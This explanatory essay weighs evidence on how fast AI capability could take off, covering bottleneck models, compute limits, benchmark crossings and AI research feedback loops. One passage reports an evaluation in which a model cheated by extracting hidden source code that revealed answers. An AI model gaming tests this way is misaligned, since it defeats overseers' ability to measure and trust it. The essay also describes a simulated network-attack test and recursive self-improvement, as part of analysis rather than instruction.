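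These three experiments don't test the prediction about acting against one's own interests, because people lose little by changing their opinion on a policy. The fourth came a little closer, though giving pennies to a well-known charity is still far from doing oneself serious harm. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

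Both effects had also shrunk five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The results are evidence against the broad idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text, but they don't settle the narrower prediction.

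### Intelligence needs other inputs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. Jones (2025) turned this suggestion into a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some that machines can do and some that only people can do. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

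The last of these is a number, θ, in the formula

rate of progress ∝ (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ),

where r is the output on each task. When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and brilliant work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which is the earlier case of σ = 0.5, where tasks combine like the stages of a journey. Jones often uses −1, which is about the median estimate from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams made up of different people.

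Suppose θ is −1 and a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines. In this model, the machine tasks then also take a third of the time. If machines become infinitely productive, that third disappears, and the laboratory can move the money it spent on machines to the human tasks, which then go 1.5 times as fast. The human tasks originally took two thirds of the total time and now take four ninths of that original total, so progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

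Most of that gain comes from the first increases in machine productivity. Doubling productivity speeds up progress by 23%, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by 68%. The effect is smaller if AI can do only some of the machine tasks, because much of a laboratory's equipment budget goes on things like buildings and microscopes. If AI does half of the machine tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks speeds up progress by only 44%.

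AI can also take over tasks from people. The next table applies Jones's formula to a laboratory where machines start with half the tasks and a third of the budget. It shows the new rate of progress as a multiple of the old one, with spending unchanged.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | No limit on machine productivity |
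|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Returns to intelligence flatten almost immediately in the top row and don't flatten at all in the bottom row. Jones's model can therefore have a steep region, which occurs where AI takes over the last human tasks, as in the earlier formula for the ceiling on research. In this example, a data centre full of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold if people still had to do half of their present tasks.

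Jones supports the claim that bottlenecks are strong with past examples. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step in designing drugs but not the others. Bottlenecks also occur across fields, so even if some fields advance quickly, the slower ones hold back the whole economy.

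The best reply is that the limit holds only if the list of tasks is fixed. A smarter researcher may find a way to skip a slow experiment, or to learn from one test what used to take ten. We can't learn from comparisons between human teams how far a much more able system could do this. Jones also expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Much of AI research is software design, although it also needs experiments.

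Kording and Marinescu apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The physical part includes anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Better control makes an excavator waste less time and fuel, but even perfect control can't make it dig faster than its engine allows. As AI grows and the physical inputs stay fixed, output levels off, which they call intelligence saturation.

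How soon returns to intelligence flatten depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu set this elasticity of substitution at 0.6. At that value, if intelligence and physical production start out equally important, unlimited intelligence would raise output only about 2.8-fold for a given amount of physical production. But nobody has measured the elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu took the figure from studies of how easily American factories replace workers with equipment, reasoning that equipment resembles physical production and workers resemble intelligence.

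The history of computing fits their view. Even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power was growing exponentially. This shows that cheap calculation alone has limited effects. The record is weaker evidence about systems that could also decide what to calculate and carry out the rest of the job.

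Physical inputs needn't stay fixed either, since capable AI could help design robots and build factories. Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow. By their figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. The price of getting an AI system to do a given task has recently halved about every six months. If that difference lasts, scarce equipment would delay the impact takeoff by years but have much less effect on a capability takeoff that happens mostly inside computers.

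### Compute for experiments

AI research depends on a physical input, computing power. Cunningham and colleagues list several shortages that could weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A developer might run short of human labour for tasks AI can't do, or of compute to run its AI researchers, test their ideas or train the next model. Much of the debate is about compute for testing ideas. If every promising algorithm needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with no extra computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

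Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on the fact that companies have a reason to use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if a 1% change in relative prices changes compute per employee by more than 1%, and complements if the change is smaller.

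Their first estimate of this elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The estimates conflict because they measure different inputs. The first counts units of compute, while the second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. If the price of compute falls by 90% while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, each unit of compute gets cheaper, but an experiment at full size costs ten times as much. Companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. On the first measure, they bought more of an input as it got cheaper, as people do with substitutes. On the second, they spent more on an input as it got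 more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 indicates substitutes and 0.89 indicates complements.

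That threshold matters for a software intelligence explosion. Above 1, growing numbers of AI researchers can make up for fixed compute, and an explosion depends on whether the return to research, r, is greater than 1. Below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so software progress could explode only if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion.

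But the ceiling on research effort could be very high. If compute and labour start out equally important, unlimited labour would only double research effort at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but would raise it more than 300-fold at 0.89. The higher elasticity leaves room for a dramatic acceleration before compute becomes a serious limit, so knowing that the inputs are complements is not enough to rule out a fast takeoff.

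Davidson's simulation for Forethought already assumes that 900 times as much labour makes software progress only about eight times as fast. In reply to the general objection that other inputs set the pace, he argues that better researchers could choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. He adds that estimates based on ordinary changes in staffing may not hold when research labour grows by a factor of hundreds, and that if some routes to better software need few large experiments, AI researchers can concentrate on those.

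Whitfill and Wu's second model can account for this reply because it includes a factor for how well researchers can predict a large AI model's behaviour from a small one. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as constant, but AIs that made such predictions better than people would raise it, and more labour would then ease the shortage of experiments. Nobody yet knows how much AIs could raise it, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

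### Slightly weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that before any AI system has an overwhelming effect on the world, slightly weaker systems will already have had large effects. In his version of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even this slow takeoff would be faster than any global growth in modern history.

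Christiano argues that when a technology is obviously valuable, many groups usually try many approaches and find most of the easy improvements early. Progress in well-funded fields is therefore usually gradual, and he thinks people who expect AI to be an exception need to explain why. He finds the comparison with chimpanzees unpersuasive because evolution wasn't selecting for skill at technology. AI developers are trying to make useful systems at every stage, so they are unlikely to overlook one that is almost good enough.

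Yudkowsky replies that large jumps do occur. Small start-ups sometimes succeed where big companies with far more money have failed. If AI has a threshold like that of a nuclear reaction, a system just below it might have little effect. If regulation keeps early systems out of the economy, economic growth may not show that a jump is coming.

Part of this disagreement comes from how people define a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, many people were working on flight, including balloons and airships, but far fewer on powered aeroplanes. Someone who expects smooth progress in crowded fields can always say after a jump that it came from a small field. That makes the theory hard to use for prediction, because an unknown method that leads to powerful AI might also come from a field that hardly anyone works in.

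Christiano answers that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In important areas, people notice it and invest in it before it takes the lead, so observers can see it gradually catch up and pass the old method. A secretive company can hide its progress for a while, so outsiders may see a jump where its staff saw steady improvement. Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario at 10% to 20%.

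Progress can be gradual even if results rise very steeply with capability. Suppose results grow tenfold with every ten points on a capability index, and capability rises steadily by 12 points a year. If a developer releases a system every month, each one is one point more capable than the last and achieves about 26% more. If it releases one a year, the curve is the same, but each system is 12 points more capable than the last and achieves about 16 times as much.

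Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on the returns to intelligence and still disagree about takeoff, because they differ mainly on how much capability rises from one system to the next. If a single new method raised it by 20 points at once, the new system would achieve a hundred times as much as the old one, and nobody would have had a chance to use or study any system in between. If rival developers are never more than a few points apart, people will have used systems nearly as good before each new one arrives, although they may have had only a few months with them if capability rises 12 points a year.

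## What AI systems have shown so far

AI systems have already passed the best people at some tasks, so their progress on those tasks can settle part of this disagreement. If capability tends to jump or stall around human level, systems should have crossed the expert range unusually fast or got stuck in it. If small gains in intelligence have large effects near expert level, results should have risen sharply there while capability rose at its usual pace.

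### How long systems took to pass people

The forum essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes how its author stopped believing that AI would go from the level of the worst human performers to that of the best almost at once. Histories compiled by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, changed the author's mind.

Chess has the longest record. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), a 1957 program played at around 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average over those 49 years. By 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, so the rate hardly changed as programs passed the best human.

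The figure for 1957 comes from a graph with no stated source, but an error of 200 rating points would change the earlier rate by only four points a year. Programs crossed the expert range in much less than 49 years. If professional level is about 2,200, programs improving at the average rate needed about 15 years to go from that level to Kasparov's rating. At that rate, a program takes about nine years to go from 200 points below the champion to 200 points above. Its expected share of the points in games against the champion rises from 24% to 76% during that time. So even in a contest where small gains near human level have large effects on results, programs can take a decade to overtake the best humans.

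Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, according to the dates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020). They improved fairly gradually until DeepMind's AlphaGo made a large leap. AlphaGo crossed the expert range in under two years, first beating a professional in October 2015 and then the world's top-ranked player in May 2017.

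Korzekwa (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to cross the range of human skill at the strategy game StarCraft. For ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, AI Impacts (2020) measured a narrower range of skill, from people untrained in the task to trained people.

| Task | Span | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
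| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Beginner to better than any human | About 21 years (1998–2018) |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| Mathematics | Slightly below children aged 9 to 12 to solving open research problems | About 5 years (2021–2026) |

AI systems have crossed the human range faster in newer tasks, which may be partly because developers spent far more on compute and research in the 2010s and 2020s than in the 1960s. A system that improves faster will cross any range sooner, so shorter crossing times don't mean that the human range is narrower in the newer tasks.

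### From exam problems to open problems

OpenAI gave a model and a group of children a test of simple word problems, which is the starting point for the last row of the table. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT.

Progress on much harder problems was even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems with known answers, published by Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, as the technology site QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026). Epoch published a corrected set between the two results, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement over those 14 months was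 still very large.

A high score on such a test shows that a system can choose and combine difficult techniques without being told which ones to use. It is weaker evidence that the system can produce new results, because every exam problem has already been solved and can be solved with existing methods. An open problem may have no solution, or none that existing methods can reach, and researchers also have to decide which problems are worth attempting.

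Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested the difference directly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he judged especially interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none.

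The same model scored about 98% on problems with known answers and 3% on open ones. Part of the gap comes from having to write proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, its argument took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. The First Proof project avoided this by using human referees. Its problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. That result falls between the 3% and the 98%, as we would expect if the hardest part is going beyond what people have already done.

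*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) also reports extra attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, and another in all four attempts. It solved three more in some attempts. The 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. If each had even a 2% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. Running more copies therefore helped with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability and did little for the rest.

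The count then rose quickly. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). We can't compare 17 with the earlier two, because OpenAI's results did not come from a fixed budget. Adamczewski and Bloom, quoting the mathematician Terence Tao, point out that companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know the success rate.

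On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent programs had checked it. The proof's release came exactly six months after the May disproof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

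This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can help produce results beyond what the best mathematicians had achieved. But Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof does not show what Claude could do alone. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also already written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still checking. If it is correct, at least one human was able to solve the problem without AI at about the same time.

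Other claims deserve more caution. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", but he called ten new results from Astra in August 2026 "big news" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes two other cases. OpenAI says it has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, but has not released the 1,147-page proof. Researchers also found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to a third, Navier–Stokes, doesn't match the accompanying paper, though they doubt that the mismatch is fatal.

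Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence of when AI will pass experts in other fields. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on tasks from fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best scored 12%. They wanted a test that would be hard for current models, so a low score was partly the aim, but it still shows that the best models can't yet do plenty of professional work.

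The date when AI passes people on a test can depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the test appeared in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with neutral software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

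### Steady capability, longer tasks

Although these crossings look sudden, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen steadily since 2024, by about 14 to 16 points a year. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores on a single benchmark can go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% while the index rises at its usual pace, because the index combines many tests of different difficulty.

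Progress inside AI companies may have sped up more than the steady trend shows. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR studied Anthropic, including its unreleased models. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. If capabilities did advance faster, some of the recent surge in results came from that faster progress rather than from each gain in capability having a larger effect.

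In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon rose 61-fold from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to GPT-5 (214 minutes), while the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 24 points. The time horizon therefore grew by about 19% with each ECI point. It grew this fast partly because errors compound over long tasks.

The measurements become unreliable where they would be most useful. METR does not trust time horizons above 16 hours, because it has too few tasks that long. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five long, difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities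 are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of AI time horizons overstate what AI can do at work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks, and OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Employees may have given newer models messier tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But the data support the view that horizons measured on tidy tasks exaggerate how much a capability gain affects ordinary work.

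### When scoring makes progress look sudden

A test can make steady progress look abrupt if it gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%. The chance that the whole answer is right then rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. On a test with 100 such questions, a model with 60% accuracy per digit would score zero more often than not.

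*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way a test is scored can make steady improvement look sudden. Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In a large collection of tests, over 92% of these cases came from two ways of scoring, both of which gave no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, scores rose smoothly as models got larger.

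Scoring explains many sudden improvements, but perhaps not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

A second reply is that real tasks often allow no partial credit either. A proof with one false step proves nothing, and a burglar who opens nine of ten locks gets nothing. For such tasks, pass-or-fail scoring measures results accurately, even though it misrepresents capability. The steep rise is then a real feature of the returns to intelligence, even though the underlying ability improved smoothly.

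The UK AI Security Institute has a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. It can be scored by how many steps a model completes or by whether it completes the whole attack. One leading model completed 16 steps on average, and the next leading model completed the whole attack in some of its runs. By the second measure, the later model had a new ability.

The underlying change could be small. If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the attack, a model that averages 16 steps fails about 4.7% of the time at each step. Halving that failure rate raises the average by 39%, to 22 steps, but more than doubles the share of complete attacks, from 22% to 47%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and if the last few are the hardest, complete attacks would be rarer at first and then increase even more sharply.

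As with other long jobs, where that sharp rise occurs depends on the number of steps, so human ability affects it only indirectly, through the networks and defences that people design.

### Revenue, adoption and output

Revenue seems to rise more steeply with capability than other outcomes do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, found that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the growth rate is constant, each point brings about 17% more revenue (10^(1/15) ≈ 1.17), and ten points bring 4.6 times as much.

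But many things besides capability affect revenue. The AI Futures Project itself mentions profit margins and the share of compute that a developer uses to serve customers rather than train models. A developer that doubles the compute it sells can earn much more with the same model. Customers also need time to discover what a system can do, so this year's revenue partly reflects last year's capability.

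Anthropic's revenue growth illustrates the problem. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also grew about 12-fold in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The periods don't quite match, but much of the growth seems to have come from new large customers rather than from greater value to each existing one. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

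Growth then slowed to 45% over the three months to September, a rate of about 4.4-fold a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to strong competition from OpenAI and to customers' dislike of some Anthropic models. Revenue therefore depends on a developer's lead over its rivals as well as on the capability of its systems, so it can be a better measure of how customers divide their spending than of what AI achieves for them.

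The share of firms that use AI and the share that report an effect on profits have changed much less. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37% of firms reported some effect on profits, the same as a year before, although large firms had greatly expanded their use of AI agents.

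One way to compare these outcomes is by how much each changes when the ECI rises by ten points, which takes about eight months at the recent pace.

| Outcome | Record | Rough change for ten ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to 214 minutes (GPT-5) | 5.5 times as long |
| Leading developer's revenue | Tenfold for 15 points | 4.6 times as much |
| Share of US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | 1.2 times as many |
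| Share of firms reporting any effect on profits | 37% in both years | No change |

This contrast holds however the index is scaled. But the last two rows come from yes-or-no questions, which can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. A firm whose profit from AI has tripled still counts as one firm, so the survey may have missed large gains at firms that were already benefiting.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both figures describe the same programmers, a 1% increase in coding activity went with only about 0.25% more releases. We would expect this if testing, review and deciding what to build limit how quickly software is released. The extra code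 may also have been worth less than the code people would have written anyway.

### Does human level mark the steep region?

The trends in chess ratings, the ECI and time horizons don't bend where AI systems pass people. Time horizons and revenue rise steeply with the ECI, but each point adds roughly the same percentage, so no particular level of ability stands out. Systems suddenly began to complete whole network attacks, at a level of ability that depended on the length of the test.

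Mathematics is the best evidence that small gains in intelligence near human level have large effects. Many mathematicians have described the change in 2026 as a phase transition, according to Quanta Magazine. Within about a year, AI went from finding forgotten papers to helping settle one of the most famous problems in the field, while the best public ECI score rose by 17 points. The strongest results came partly from unreleased models, so the true gain in capability may have been larger than the public scores show.

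Such a surge could happen even if AI's mathematical ability improved at a constant rate, provided that many open problems were just beyond the best mathematicians. But many of the open problems that AI solved were neglected rather than difficult. Bloom writes that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. In November 2026 volunteers used a website to put their AI agents to work on mathematical problems. Within days the site reported 2,616 solved problems, but many were minor and some had been wrongly translated into Lean (Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*). The amount of work that AI agents can do could explain most of those results. It doesn't explain the solutions to famous problems on which able mathematicians had worked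 for decades, which suggest that small gains in ability just above the best humans have large effects.

If a backlog explains these results too, the surge should fade unless capability keeps rising, but a few months of results are not enough to tell.

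## Whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough

AI research can keep speeding up AI progress only if each gain in capability adds more research than the next gain requires. In autumn 2026, economists tried to use data on recent AI progress to estimate whether this condition holds.

### The condition for lasting acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the feedback strength, G, by multiplying three elasticities:

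G = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency.

Progress speeds up by itself only if G is above 1.

Earlier forecasters put r, the return to research, anywhere from below 1 to about 4. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing two growth rates. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that developers can train a system to the same level with about a third of the compute they needed a year earlier. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power, has also roughly tripled each year. Because the two grew at about the same rate, their estimate of r is about 1.

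The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how capability responds to software efficiency. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, and the paper assumes that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. This gives an elasticity of about 6.5 on the paper's scale.

The middle term, the returns to intelligence within AI research, is how much more research a developer gets done when its systems gain one ECI point. A steep region in AI research would be a range of scores in which this number is unusually high. The authors have "almost no evidence" for its value, so they calculate the value at which G would reach 1, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more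 productive.

Suppose software efficiency doubles, which adds 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort also has to double to keep progress from slowing down. If each point adds 9% to research effort, effort grows by only about 50%, and progress becomes a quarter slower. If each point adds 15%, effort doubles and the pace stays the same. If each point adds 30%, effort nearly quadruples and progress becomes almost twice as fast.

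### What one more point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. They compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.59.

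The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on one, it objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

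Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work makes up a third of research inputs and they become four times as productive, total research effort rises to only about 1.6 times its previous level (the cube root of 4).

The next table shows how much these choices matter. It uses the paper's values for the other two terms and assumes that each gain built up over the same 16 points.

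| Assumed effect of the 16-point rise | Extra research effort per point | Feedback strength | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research becomes 4 times as productive | 9% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| All research becomes twice as productive | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| People's work, a third of the inputs, becomes 4 times as productive | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| All research becomes 1.4 times as productive | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

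In September 2026, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of 1.7, but they chose a generous productivity figure to show that even this falls short, and they applied it to all research effort. Correcting only for the share of work that people do raises the factor to 5.3, which is within Naam's range. With the other two terms unchanged, Naam's range corresponds to a gain of 1.5% to 3% per point. A lower return to research would also weaken the feedback, and Naam puts much weight on diminishing returns.

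All these figures are averages over 16 points, so they can't show whether the latest models have already reached a steep region. Suppose engineers' productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to 4 times over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but it would be about 4% per point at first and 16% at the end, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

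The threshold is uncertain because estimates of r depend on how fast software has improved. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year while research effort triples, the threshold is 18% per point. At least one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, counting everything developers do after the main training. At that rate the threshold would fall to about 7%, and even a gain of 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency only triples, r falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 22%.

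### How many copies is a smarter system worth?

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the middle term, which uses two numbers instead of asking engineers how productive they feel. The first is how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as one more ECI point. The second is the share of research spending that goes to running those AI researchers, which indicates how much the developer gains from having more of them.

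An older study of how developers can trade training compute against running compute implies that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. If a developer spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, each point then adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, the same range as Naam's estimate implies. To reach the 15% threshold, the developer would have to spend more than half its budget on AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more copies, and the whole budget would barely be enough if a point is worth 15% more.

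Developers don't publish this share, and the older study did not examine systems doing AI research. One point might be worth far more than 30% extra copies if a slightly better researcher could find results that thousands of copies of a weaker one would miss, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's chess example suggests. In a steep region of AI research, the number of copies that one more point is worth would increase sharply.

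A randomised trial would give better evidence than either method. A developer could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they would most like to see, because nobody has yet measured how research productivity changes with capability in this way.

### Crossing a steep region

Suppose, for illustration, that a steep region is ten ECI points wide, which corresponds to a 4.7-fold gain in software efficiency. Suppose also that efficiency is tripling every year when a developer's systems enter the region, and that compute and human labour stay fixed. That pace adds about seven points a year, roughly half the ECI's recent annual rise, which also reflects growing compute.

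Let A be software efficiency. If a given amount of research effort always adds the same absolute amount of efficiency, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(G−1). The table shows how long the developer takes to cross the region.

| Extra research effort per point | Feedback strength | Time to cross ten points | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.585 | 24 months | 0.5 times |
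| 15% | 1 | 17 months | The same |
| 30% | 1.95 | 9 months | 4.3 times |

At 9%, progress slows to about half its original pace, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than research effort. At 30%, the same ten points take less than half as long, and progress speeds up to more than four times its original pace.

If the gain then falls back to 9% per point, progress starts to slow. The next ten points take about five and a half months, and the ten after that take about ten months. Progress returns to its original pace roughly 23 points beyond the steep region. So a steep region speeds up progress only temporarily, and lasting acceleration requires returns that stay steep as capability increases.

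The burst could still make systems much more capable. In this example, the developer covers 30 points in about two years, ten of them inside the steep region. Without that region, they would take almost 13 years. That estimate is unrealistic because compute and staff would not stay fixed for so long, but the comparison shows how much a brief rise in the returns to intelligence could matter.

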